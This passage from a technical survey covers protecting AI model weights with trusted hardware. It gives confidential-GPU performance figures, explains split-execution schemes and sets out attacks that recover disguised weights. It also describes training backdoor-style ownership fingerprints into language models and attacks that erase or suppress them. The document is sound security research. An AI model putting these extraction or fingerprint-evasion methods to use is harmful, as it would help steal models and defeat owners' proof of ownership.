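They then recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a feature of NVIDIA's software that stores a sequence of launches and replays it with a single command. The step now took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, or 1.04 times as long. The GPU did the same arithmetic with or without the graph, so nearly all of the earlier slowdown came from sending the commands one by one.

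The formula doesn't fully account for the first result. Asad and Grunseid give the extra time per launch as about 12 microseconds, which would add 2,172 microseconds over 181 launches. The measured increase was 3,714 microseconds, or about 20.5 per launch. They do not explain the difference, but they call 12 microseconds a floor and report about 31 per launch when all eight GPUs belong to one confidential group. Verma and Drean's figures for a B300 imply about 19 extra microseconds per launch. They also found that the overhead roughly doubled when a Blackwell GPU worked in a group, and they could not identify the reason. An owner should therefore use a range of 12 to 31 microseconds per launch.

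Commercial serving software rarely records a whole step as one graph. Asad and Grunseid found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, broke the graph at every attention layer and still made about 185 launches per step. For a 9-billion-parameter model serving eight requests, this lengthened each step by half, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The same 2.3 milliseconds would add only about 10% to a 22-millisecond step. The percentage slowdown is therefore largest for small models with few users, because their steps are short.

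### Why published figures disagree

NVIDIA's own tests broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s with patched software lost 1.0% to 7.5% of its throughput. The average loss was about 4%, and only two of the 14 loads tested reached the "up to 98%" of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises.

Yin and Wang, who work for the vendor Phala, found performance losses of 1% to 28% with vLLM on a B300. The 1% loss came from a lightly loaded server, where the GPU had idle time. In one of the heavier tests, confidential mode cut throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second. Turning off asynchronous scheduling, which prepares the next step early, raised it to 4,104. Asynchronous scheduling normally makes vLLM faster, but in confidential mode it added work without saving time.

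They also tried moving the copy to a worker thread, the fix Asad and Grunseid used. With 512 simultaneous requests, this reached 92% of unprotected speed. They write in the abstract that it recovered up to 92% of the lost performance, but according to the paper's figures it recovered about half.

Measurements on the older H100 also vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 and lost 4% to 8% of throughput, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) lost 15% of throughput with a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5% with a 30-billion-parameter one. The first token took 22% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

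Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, report the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed instead of the unprotected one. These percentages are the extra capacity an owner would need to serve the same number of users. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity and warn against relying on tests at low load. In confidential mode, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without protection.

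*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures than either of these H100 studies. Its system, EnclaveX, addresses a weakness in how companies often run confidential virtual machines. An administrator of Kubernetes, the software that manages many cloud services, can open a command line inside the virtual machine and inspect its contents. EnclaveX therefore attests each application separately and gives decryption keys only to the approved one.

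On an H200 GPU, EnclaveX itself caused no measurable slowdown, but confidential mode did. The reported throughput overhead was 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. The time between tokens rose by 74% and 35% respectively, which suggests that the throughput percentages, too, are relative to the protected speed. If so, confidential mode reduced throughput by about two-fifths for single requests and a quarter for batches of 64. Schambach and colleagues used a small 8-billion-parameter model, and fixed delays take up a larger share of its short steps. Their early-2025 serving software may also have lacked the later patches.

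They are among the few to have timed attestation, which took about 1.2 seconds for the virtual machine, GPU and application together. Attestation would take longer in a real deployment. The verifier ran on the same machine, so there was no network delay, and they skipped some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model.

Differences in software, model size and load could explain much of the spread in these results, but no study has varied them all on the same hardware. An owner can use 15% to 25% as a first estimate of the slowdown in serving, then test the actual model with and without protection.

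### Running the model on a processor alone

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, using hardware supplied by Intel, ran the same 7-billion-parameter model entirely on an Intel server processor. SGX reduced throughput or increased the time per token by 5% to 6%, and TDX by 6% to 11%. Up to about half of the TDX slowdown would also occur in an unprotected virtual machine.

Running the model across two processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24% and SGX's to as much as 230%. Encrypting the traffic between the processors contributed to the slowdown, but the larger cause was that the TEE software could not reliably keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. A 70-billion-parameter model was too large for one processor's memory on this machine, and it took more than 200 milliseconds per token when spread over two, which is slower than the average person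 reads.

GPUs are much faster than CPUs but cost more to rent. For small batches and short prompts, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at batches of about 128. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), confidential mode does not support dividing one GPU among several users, so an owner cannot save money by renting part of a confidential GPU.

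### Beyond one server

Until recently, protecting even a single multi-GPU server was difficult. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trained models on four GPUs and encrypted every message between them. Each training step took 8.68 times as long on average. For Hopper servers, NVIDIA introduced a mode that gives all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and leaves NVLink unencrypted to save time.

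Blackwell's encrypted NVLink removed the need for that compromise, but support for it arrived late. NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell in its August 2025 release notes, whereas its current documentation covers up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s inside one confidential virtual machine. They point out that the host still runs the software that configures the NVLink switches, and that attestation does not cover this software.

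The next step is to protect a whole rack, and NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA announced the system at the CES trade show in 2026. NVIDIA now lists the platform's chips as in full production. It promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack, but its product page gives no measurements.

Traffic between racks, or between ordinary servers, has to travel over InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin extends confidential computing across the rack, but its description does not mention these outside links. The owner should therefore plan to encrypt that traffic in software.

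Moving data between GPUs in different servers is slow in confidential mode on the hardware that has been tested. Large training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's operations guide lists it as unsupported in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked on B200s in 2026. Data therefore has to pass through the host processor at each end. For H100 servers, Chrapek and colleagues put the resulting limit at 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. Encrypting the network traffic with a standard method such as IPsec can add up to 90% overhead.

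Suppose two servers each hold a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and train it together. After every step they must combine their gradients, which take up 140 GB in 16-bit form. Sending them takes 3.5 seconds at 40 GB/s but 47 seconds at 3 GB/s, not counting any slowdown from IPsec. Full training across servers is therefore possible but probably impractical on this hardware. Training a small set of added weights is more realistic, because the servers exchange gradients only for those weights.

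A standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid report that the hardware and driver support was not yet available for their B200 system.

### Settings to check

An owner whose protected model is unexpectedly slow should check these settings first.

| Setting | Symptom if it is wrong |
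|---|---|
| CUDA graphs switched on, covering as much of each step as possible | Slow token generation, worst with a small model or few users |
| Token copy moved to a worker thread, or asynchronous scheduling switched off | Throughput falls by up to 40%, while GPU activity and power use also fall |
| Tensor parallelism limited to the GPUs the model needs | The loss grows as prompts get longer |
| A loader that copies weights through several sessions | Loading takes minutes instead of seconds |
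| OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer | Slow copies between the processor and the GPU |
| Automatic tuning that uses the GPU's global timer | The software chooses slow kernels, because the usual event timers are inaccurate in confidential mode |
| Persistence mode switched on | The GPU needs a reset after the last program using it closes |
| A driver that supports encrypted NVLink, with NVLink enabled | NVLink is missing inside the virtual machine, and traffic between GPUs can drop to about 10 MB/s |
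| Sub-NUMA clustering switched off, for models that run on a processor | The overhead rises from about 5% to 42% |

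## Splitting a model that does not fit

Some owners have to ship a model to phones, cameras or cars, where the TEE is small and the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has no confidential mode. Split execution runs part of the model inside the TEE and the rest on the unprotected accelerator. This is much faster than running the whole model in the TEE. But researchers have broken many of the schemes that try to keep weights secret this way, including some that appeared at leading conferences in 2025.

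### What a split can protect

A split can hide the user's input from the host, check that the accelerator calculated correctly, or hide the weights from the host. The goal depends on who the host is. When a hospital sends scans to a cloud service that runs its own model, the service already has the weights, and the hospital wants to hide the scans from it. When a company ships a model to a customer's phone, the customer is the host and already knows the input, but the company wants to hide the weights. A scheme designed to protect the hospital's scans may not protect those weights.

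Nearly all splits rely on the difference between linear and non-linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. These multiplications take up most of the computing time, and their matrices hold most of the weights. The non-linear steps in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, take little computing time. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) found that these steps took about 1.5% of the computation in the image model VGG16. A TEE can therefore run the non-linear steps itself and send the multiplications to the accelerator.

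### Slalom hides the input and checks the answer

Slalom was an early system of this type, and many later ones borrow from it. Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input X is (1, 2). The correct output XW is (8, 9). Slalom obtains it without showing X to the accelerator:

1. Before any request arrives, the TEE picks a random mask R, say (5, 7), and computes RW = (31, 33).
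2. When the input arrives, the TEE sends X + R = (6, 9) to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator multiplies this by W and returns (39, 42).
4. The TEE subtracts RW and gets (8, 9).

This works because (X + R)W = XW + RW. The real system rounds all numbers to integers and works with remainders after division by a large prime. A masked number is then equally likely to take any value, so it reveals nothing about the input as long as the TEE never reuses a mask. Tramèr and Boneh found that the rounding reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

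The host might still return a wrong answer. Repeating the multiplication inside the TEE would cancel the savings from outsourcing it, so Slalom uses a test that takes less computation, which Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE picks a secret random vector s and computes Ws in advance. If s is (3, 5), then Ws is (11, 29). To check the output Y = (8, 9), the TEE multiplies Y by s, which gives 8 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 69, and X by Ws, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 29 = 69. The results match, so the TEE accepts the output. If the host had returned (9, 9), the first result would have been 72, and the TEE would have rejected it.

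A wrong answer can pass if its errors happen to cancel out. The output (13, 6) is too high by 5 and too low by 3, and 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0, so it passes when s is (3, 5). But the host doesn't know s and can only guess. If the TEE draws each entry of s at random from a set of |S| values, then

probability that a wrong answer passes ≤ 1/|S|

and k independent tests reduce the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. Tramèr and Boneh drew from about a million values and ran the test twice, which leaves less than one chance in a trillion per layer. For a model with 50 layers, they put the host's chance of passing off any wrong result at less than one in 22 billion.

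The test needs one multiplication for each number in the input and one for each number in the output. That saves nothing in the small example, but for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the test needs 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the layer itself.

With both masking and testing on, Slalom ran image models 4 to 11 times faster than an SGX enclave running the whole model. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave, so the split still lost most of the GPU's advantage. Slalom's speedup excludes the time to prepare the masks. Computing RW takes as much work as computing XW, so a TEE that prepares its own masks still does the heavy multiplication, but does it earlier. Preparing masks in advance suits a service that is idle for long periods and then has to answer quickly.

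Slalom does not protect model ownership, because the accelerator holds W in plaintext. In the example, the host can read the weights 2, 1, 3 and 4 from the GPU's memory. Tramèr and Boneh state that Slalom does not try to hide the weights from the untrusted processor. They list "model privacy" among its guarantees, but they use the term to mean that a remote client learns nothing about the server's model.

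Newer work on language models can have the same limit. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) replaces Slalom's masks with differentially private noise, which is random noise scaled to limit what an observer can learn, and so avoids rounding the model to integers. On models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the split model ran nearly twice as fast as the whole model did inside Intel TDX, and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. When the intermediate data went to the GPU without noise, an attacker could reconstruct the user's prompt with almost 80% accuracy. SpliTEE prevents this, but it assumes that the host is a service provider that already holds the weights.

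### Four ways to hide the weights

**DarkneTZ** keeps the layers nearest the output inside the TEE and leaves the others on the accelerator in plaintext. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) followed the DarkneTZ paper and protected only the final classification layer. This split does not change the model's accuracy, and one layer adds little work for the TEE, but it protects very little of the model. In ResNet18, an image model, the final layer for a ten-category task has only 5,120 of about 11 million weights. Zhang and colleagues describe DarkneTZ as the leading method for protecting the privacy of training data, which is a different aim from hiding the weights.

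**SOTER** (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) disguises the weights it sends to the accelerator by multiplying all the weights of a layer by a secret number. The TEE then divides the accelerator's result by the same number. If the secret is 7, the accelerator receives 14, 7, 21 and 28 in place of 2, 1, 3 and 4. The TEE also runs a random selection of layers itself, and it mixes in test inputs whose correct outputs it already has, so that it can detect a host that tampers with the results.

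SOTER took up to 72.6% less time per prediction than a system that ran the whole model in an enclave, and it was as accurate as the unprotected model. Splits without SOTER's tamper checks were somewhat faster. SOTER's disguise is weak, however, because it multiplies all the weights in a layer by the same number, which leaves their proportions unchanged. A host that can guess the size of one weight can work out the others in that layer.

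**TransLinkGuard** is designed for transformers, the type of model behind most language systems. It shuffles the rows and columns of the weight matrices into a secret order, so the weights produce nonsense on their own. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains how the model still works. Through most of each layer, the data arrive in a shuffled order that matches the weights, and the two shuffles cancel out. At one point, the data come out in their ordinary order, but the next matrix needs them in a secret one. The accelerator has to send the data to the TEE, which adds a mask, puts the numbers in the secret order and sends them back. The accelerator multiplies them by the matrix, and the TEE then subtracts the mask's effect. Because the model cannot continue without the TEE, this exchange acts as an authorisation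 step.

Saini and colleagues built their own version of this design for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their version produced 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 for the unprotected model. Both scored 82.34% on a set of mathematical word problems.

**Amulet** disguises the whole model in advance and involves the TEE only twice per prediction, once to mask the input and once to unmask the output. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, do this by multiplying matrices on both sides by secret random ones. A disguise of this type can pass from layer to layer. If the TEE turns the input X into PXQ, and the accelerator holds Q⁻¹WT in place of W, then the accelerator computes

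PXQ × Q⁻¹WT = P(XW)T

which is the correct output in a new disguise. The next layer's weights can cancel T in the same way. Non-linear steps need more care, because mixing numbers together changes which of them are negative. Amulet packs the inputs of such a step into a larger matrix, disguises and shuffles that, and then shrinks the result to its normal size.

Mao and colleagues report that predictions with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as in the unprotected model, but were 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model inside the TEE. Accuracy was almost unchanged because the only errors came from rounding. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards. They also give a mathematical proof, which most such schemes lack, that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. But Amulet prepares the disguise once and reuses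 it for every request, so a host can study it indefinitely. An owner would be wise to wait for independent researchers to attack the scheme before relying on it for valuable weights.

### How much an attacker recovers

Zhang and colleagues tested five splits against a host that had only modest resources. The host could see everything outside the TEE and download public models. It could also ask the protected model to label some images, but fewer than 1% of the number in the training set. The attack had three steps:

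1. Work out the model's architecture and download a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights into the public model, first undoing any disguise.
3. Train the result on the labels collected from the protected model.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same attack on a model that was entirely inside the TEE, so the attacker had only the public model to start from. They tested three image models on four datasets each. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The last column gives the copy's accuracy as a multiple of its accuracy when the whole model was in the TEE, averaged over all 12 cases.

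| Protection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet: linear layers disguised, the rest in the TEE | 91.6% | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| Serdab: first four layers in the TEE | 93.9% | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ: last layer in the TEE | 87.6% | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude: largest 1% of weights in the TEE | 89.9% | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER: 20% of layers in the TEE, the rest disguised | 92.6% | 79.3% | 3.76 |
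| TEESlice | 31.4% | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 19.9% | 15.4% | 1.00 |

For ResNet18, all five older splits let the attacker build a copy within 2 to 12 percentage points of the original. ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, and the attacker recovered 95% of its disguised weights. Results varied between models, though. For AlexNet trained on the STL10 dataset, the attacker's copy reached only 38% against SOTER and 36% against ShadowNet, compared with 77% for an unprotected model.

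Putting more of the model inside the TEE can bring the attack down to the benchmark, but it leaves little computation for the accelerator. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with the four splits that allow it, the TEE had to do between 82% and 95% of the computation on average, depending on the scheme. The amount was also hard to predict, so an owner would have to attack each model to find out how much protection it needs. When the TEE took the last layers of AlexNet, 39% of the computation was enough on STL10, but 100% was necessary on CIFAR-10.

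### Why a public model helps the attacker

Most owners fine-tune a public model on private data, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the root of the problem. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, so any layer left outside the TEE reveals some of what the owner added. The attacker can fill in the hidden layers with those of the public model, which are already close to the owner's.

The public model also helps an attacking host undo a disguise. Take the weight matrix from the Slalom example, whose columns are (2, 3) and (1, 4). Suppose a scheme swaps the columns and multiplies (1, 4) by 5 and (2, 3) by 10, so the host sees (5, 20) and (20, 30). In the public model, the same columns are (2.1, 2.9) and (0.9, 4.1). The host can recover the secret order by comparing ratios. The ratio in (5, 20) is 1 to 4, which is close to that in (0.9, 4.1), and the ratio in (20, 30) is 2 to 3,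 which is close to that in (2.1, 2.9). A false match is much less likely when each column has thousands of numbers instead of two. The public model also gives the approximate size of each column, and the host can improve on that estimate by training on a few labels.

A stronger disguise would prevent this but would take too long to remove. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding an independent random number to every weight. The host would learn almost nothing from the result. But to remove the effect of the random matrix R, the TEE would have to compute XR, which is as much work as computing XW. Practical schemes therefore use disguises that take little computation to undo.

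Zhou and colleagues show that the weight disguises in several leading schemes combine just four operations. Each leaves something that the attacker can use:

- Reordering the columns leaves each column intact.
- Multiplying a column by a number leaves its proportions intact.
- A sparse mask changes only a small fraction of the weights.
- A low-rank mask changes every weight, but it builds all the changes from a few underlying patterns, so anything outside those patterns remains visible.

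Their attack, Collapse, works against any combination of the four. Many systems change the disguise every few rounds to stop an attacker from studying it, but each change shows the host the same weights in a different disguise. Collapse lines up these versions, uses them to work out the low-rank mask, and finds the positions that the sparse mask has changed. It then removes the remaining errors by training on a small set of labels from the protected model. Zhou and colleagues report that it extracted accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all of which appeared in 2025.

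ArrowCloak's record is discouraging because it was designed in response to an attack that matched columns against a public model. A second attack on ArrowCloak, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), needs even less information, using only the public model, the architecture and the disguised weights. It first estimates and removes the mask that the columns share, then finds the best one-to-one match between the disguised columns and the public ones, and finally works out the remaining factors. The attacker does not need to query the protected model, so the owner cannot stop the attack by limiting queries.

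Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns together and alters rows. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced the accuracy of Collapse's copies, on average, to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against the original Collapse, without adapting the attack to the new disguise. They do not claim that the disguise is secure in general, and earlier schemes also withstood the attacks their designers had in mind.

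A model trained from scratch is better protected, because the attacker has no closely related public model to compare it with. It is still exposed to attacks on the masks.

### Why reused masks fail

TransLinkGuard's authorisation step depends on a mask, and the TEE has to calculate the mask's effect on the result. If the mask is fresh and random, the TEE must multiply it by a large weight matrix. Saini and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B this matrix takes up 224 MB in the required format and the multiplication takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer. Over 32 layers, that adds more than two seconds per token.

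A much faster method stores a few noise vectors with their effects and builds every mask as a random mixture of them. With ten stored vectors, the calculation falls to 0.23 milliseconds per layer and the memory to 0.7 MB. Saini and colleagues argue that designers have little choice but to do this with large language models. However, the masks become predictable because they are all mixtures of the same ten vectors.

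A small example shows how the host can exploit this. Suppose the TEE stores one noise vector, which is (1, 2) after shuffling. Every mask the host sees is then a multiple of it, such as (3, 6) or (5, 10). When the host submits zeros, the TEE returns the mask alone, so the host can discover that twice the first number minus the second is zero for every mask. The host next submits (1, 0) and does the same calculation on the result. The mask contributes nothing, so the host does not need to know which one the TEE used. The answer is 2 if the TEE kept the two numbers in order and −1 if it swapped them, which reveals the secret order.

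The full attack does this for all 14,336 positions in a layer of Llama 3 8B. It took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took about 101 minutes. Once the host knows the order, it can restore the weights to their original order. The recovered Llama model had the same accuracy as the original and ran at the full 240 tokens per second without the TEE.

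Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system with stored masks, so the result applies to other versions only if they also store masks. They assumed that the host can feed chosen values into the masking step, which is reasonable because the host controls the accelerator that supplies those values. Storing more vectors only lengthens the attack in proportion, and a TEE with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 per layer. Using a random selection of the vectors each time didn't stop the attack either.

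SOTER's tamper check has the same weakness, because it builds its test inputs from ten stored ones. In simulation, a host that collected enough traffic could tell the tests from real data, answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. Slalom's check avoids this problem because its secret vector s, although also reused, never leaves the TEE. The host therefore has nothing to analyse, and the chance of an undetected error grows only in proportion to the number of checks.

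Fresh masks would stop the attack on TransLinkGuard, but preparing them would take a phone's TEE more than two seconds per token, or at least 37 minutes for 1,000 tokens. They also wouldn't protect a fine-tuned model from column matching, because a public model helps an attacker undo the secret order.

### Keeping everything private inside the TEE

TEESlice, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps private weights in the TEE instead of disguising them. The owner takes a public model as a fixed backbone and trains small added pieces, called slices, on the private data. Because the backbone's weights never change, they contain nothing private, so the backbone can run on the accelerator in plaintext while the slices stay in the TEE. During training, the method repeatedly removes the least important slices, continuing only while accuracy stays within 1% of the target. In the finished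 models, the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average.

A host could use the data passing between the backbone and the slices to work out what the slices do, because that data includes their inputs and outputs. TEESlice therefore masks the data and checks the accelerator's results in the same way as Slalom. Slalom's main limitation doesn't matter here, because the accelerator receives only weights that are already public.

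On a desktop computer with SGX and an older GPU, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 when the whole model ran in the enclave and 103 to 495 on an unprotected GPU. Accuracy fell by 0.34% on average, excluding AlexNet, which improved because the backbone was a better model. The largest loss was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, from 79.9% to 76.8%. An attacker's copy of a model protected by TEESlice was on average 1.23 times as accurate as a copy of a model kept entirely in the TEE. In a separate test with more queries, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

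The TEESlice paper also tested BART, a language model from before the era of chatbots, and found that an attacker gained nothing from seeing the backbone. For large language models, it suggests LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Those weights would fit easily in a TEE, but the masks would require too much data. Because the backbone is public, the model provider can calculate the masks' effects in advance and send the results to the phone in encrypted form. For a backbone the size of Llama 3 8B, these results would come to about 5.5 MB per token at four bytes per number, or 5.5 GB for every 1,000 tokens. TEESlice therefore suits image models and small language models, but it would need a more compact way to hide the data before it could protect a chatbot on a phone.

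TZ-LLM avoids splitting the model by streaming all of it through a phone's TrustZone and decrypting the weights there as they are needed. The untrusted side never receives the weights in any usable form, so an attacker has no disguised or masked weights to analyse. However, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 GB, and a phone that reads 2 GB per second from storage would need two seconds to load it, which is too slow to repeat for every token. Streaming therefore works best if TrustZone has enough memory to keep most of the weights between tokens and can use the phone's accelerator securely, both of which depend on the phone's manufacturer.

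### Choosing an approach

These methods are unnecessary if the device has a confidential GPU or if the whole model runs fast enough in the TEE. Otherwise, the choice among them depends mainly on how the owner trained the model and how much a leak would harm the owner.

| Situation | Approach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The host may have the weights, and the owner wants to protect inputs or check answers | Slalom, or SpliTEE to protect a language model's prompts | No protection of ownership |
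| A small model that can run slowly | The whole model in the TEE, loaded in pieces if necessary | No help from the accelerator |
| An image model or small language model that the owner can build on a public backbone | TEESlice | The owner has to train the model this way from the start, and every query needs fresh masks |
| A language model on a phone whose manufacturer will cooperate | Streaming through TrustZone, as in TZ-LLM | Loading time, and heavy use of protected memory |
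| A model trained from scratch that needs the accelerator | Amulet | 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than no protection, and no long record of surviving attacks |
| A fine-tuned model that would cost little to lose | SOTER, TSQP or ArrowCloak | A capable attacker can recover a close copy |
| A model that would be very costly to lose | Keep it on a server with a confidential GPU | The device needs a network connection |

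## Adding ownership fingerprints across several trusted machines

The machine that adds fingerprints to a model is a weak point, because it holds both the unmarked model and the full list of secret prompts and responses. Cheng and colleagues propose dividing the work among several TEEs, each of which adds some of the fingerprints to its own copy of the model, and then merging the copies. They propose this because TEEs have limited resources, but a single confidential GPU can now fingerprint a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing the work can still reduce how many of the secret prompts and responses any one machine holds, but it also puts the unmarked model on more machines.

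### Training a fingerprint into a model

Research papers usually call a fingerprint's secret prompt a key, although it has nothing to do with encryption. To add n fingerprints, Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to reduce a total loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour:

L = a × L_task + b × (1/n) × Σ ℓ(M(kᵢ), rᵢ) + c × R

Here M is the model, kᵢ and rᵢ are the secret prompts and responses, and a, b and c are weights the owner chooses. L_task measures errors on ordinary tasks. The middle term measures how badly the model reproduces its fingerprints, and R penalizes drift from the original model.

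The recall term in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right response. This loss is 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%.

The owner has to choose what the secret prompts look like. A random-token prompt is a string of unrelated words, such as "casinos nationally dresses lbs". Nothing like it occurs in normal use, so learning it barely affects the model's other answers. But a host can easily recognise such a prompt and refuse to answer it.

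A natural prompt looks like something a user might write. Cheng and colleagues picked a random English word, asked another language model for a paragraph starting with it, and kept the first 16 tokens as the prompt. The response was another random word. A host cannot easily filter out these prompts, but training the model to give absurd answers to normal sentences damages its ability to answer similar sentences properly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

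Weight averaging during training reduces the damage. After each step, the program moves every weight part of the way back to its original value. Nasery and colleagues move it three-quarters of the way, so if a step raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.4, the weight ends at 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 2.1. Changes that encode the fingerprints persist because they recur at every step, while accidental changes fade. The researchers also add text that the original model generated to the training data, to help preserve the model's normal behaviour.

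Hosts often wrap a user's question in extra instructions, which can stop the model from responding correctly to a secret prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested ten such wrappers on Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, after adding 1,024 fingerprints. The base model gave the correct response 62% of the time, and a version trained to follow instructions did so 47% of the time. Wrappers that put text after the question reduced correct responses the most. One, an instruction to answer poetically in the style of Shakespeare, cut the base model's rate to 8.5%.

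Training with 20 other wrappers raised recall to at least 98% in both versions. The instruction-following version remained as useful as before, but the basic model's score on standard tests fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Stronger weight averaging raised that score to 0.50 but lowered recall to 94%.

### How many fingerprints survive

Cheng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B's usefulness on shortened versions of six tests covering reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness. With natural prompts and weight averaging, the model stayed close to its original score with up to 1,024 fingerprints. Adding all 1,024 took about an hour on four NVIDIA L4 GPUs with 24 GB of memory each.

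A customer may later fine-tune the model. To simulate this, the researchers trained their fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions and answers.

| Fingerprints added | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Adding fingerprints beyond about 2,000 achieves little. When the number added rises from 2,048 to 8,192, only 209 more remain after fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues found that a model recalls each fingerprint less confidently when it holds more of them, so more are close to being forgotten.

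They raised the limit by choosing less absurd responses. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, picks an answer that is unusual but still sensible. Suppose the model gives five possible next words probabilities of 60%, 25%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The first two add up to more than 80%, so the method treats them as the expected answers and picks one of the other three at random. For a sentence about proteins that breaks off after "play a vital role", one response begins "as enzymes in the body". Because the model already gives such answers some probability, it needs less retraining to produce them.

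With this method, Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama 3.1 8B without making it significantly less useful. When they added 8,192 fingerprints and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, over 60% of them (more than 4,900) survived. An unmarked model may occasionally give the same unusual answer by chance, so the owner has to check several fingerprints before claiming ownership.

Their tests also suggest that an owner should not rely on 712 of 1,024 fingerprints surviving. They tested natural prompts with random responses on Llama 3.1 8B, a design much like the earlier one. Only 9% of 1,024 fingerprints survived fine-tuning when they used the measures against forgetting, and 40% when they did not. The two papers share several authors, but the models and training settings differed, and neither paper explains the gap.

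Even with Perinucleus responses, the measures against forgetting raised the model's average test score from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced fingerprint survival from 97% to 77%. Another option is to simulate a customer's fine-tuning while adding the fingerprints, and to train the model to recall them both before and after the simulated fine-tuning. Without the other measures, this raised survival from 97.1% to 99.3%, but it requires more computing.

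Whether fingerprints survive also depends on the data the customer uses for further training. Nasery and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems erased fewer fingerprints than training on Alpaca's general instructions, probably because the problems looked less like the secret prompts. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) reports the same pattern for fingerprints added by editing a model's weights directly. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of fingerprints that survived was 6.1 percentage points higher after mathematics training.

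### Deliberate removal

A customer who sets out to remove fingerprints can do so much more effectively than one who fine-tunes for other reasons. *MEraser* (2025) describes an attack that trains the model on deliberately mismatched prompts and answers. About 300 examples erased every fingerprint from three models under both fingerprinting schemes tested, and the models still worked acceptably.

A host can also leave the fingerprints in the weights and interfere with the model's answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues used this and similar attacks against ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). They evaded nine of them on 94% to 100% of secret prompts while keeping the model useful, and the tenth on 65%. Perinucleus fingerprints were among those that failed completely. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language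 Models* (2026) shows that a host can suppress the fingerprint responses by running several models together and checking their answers against each other.

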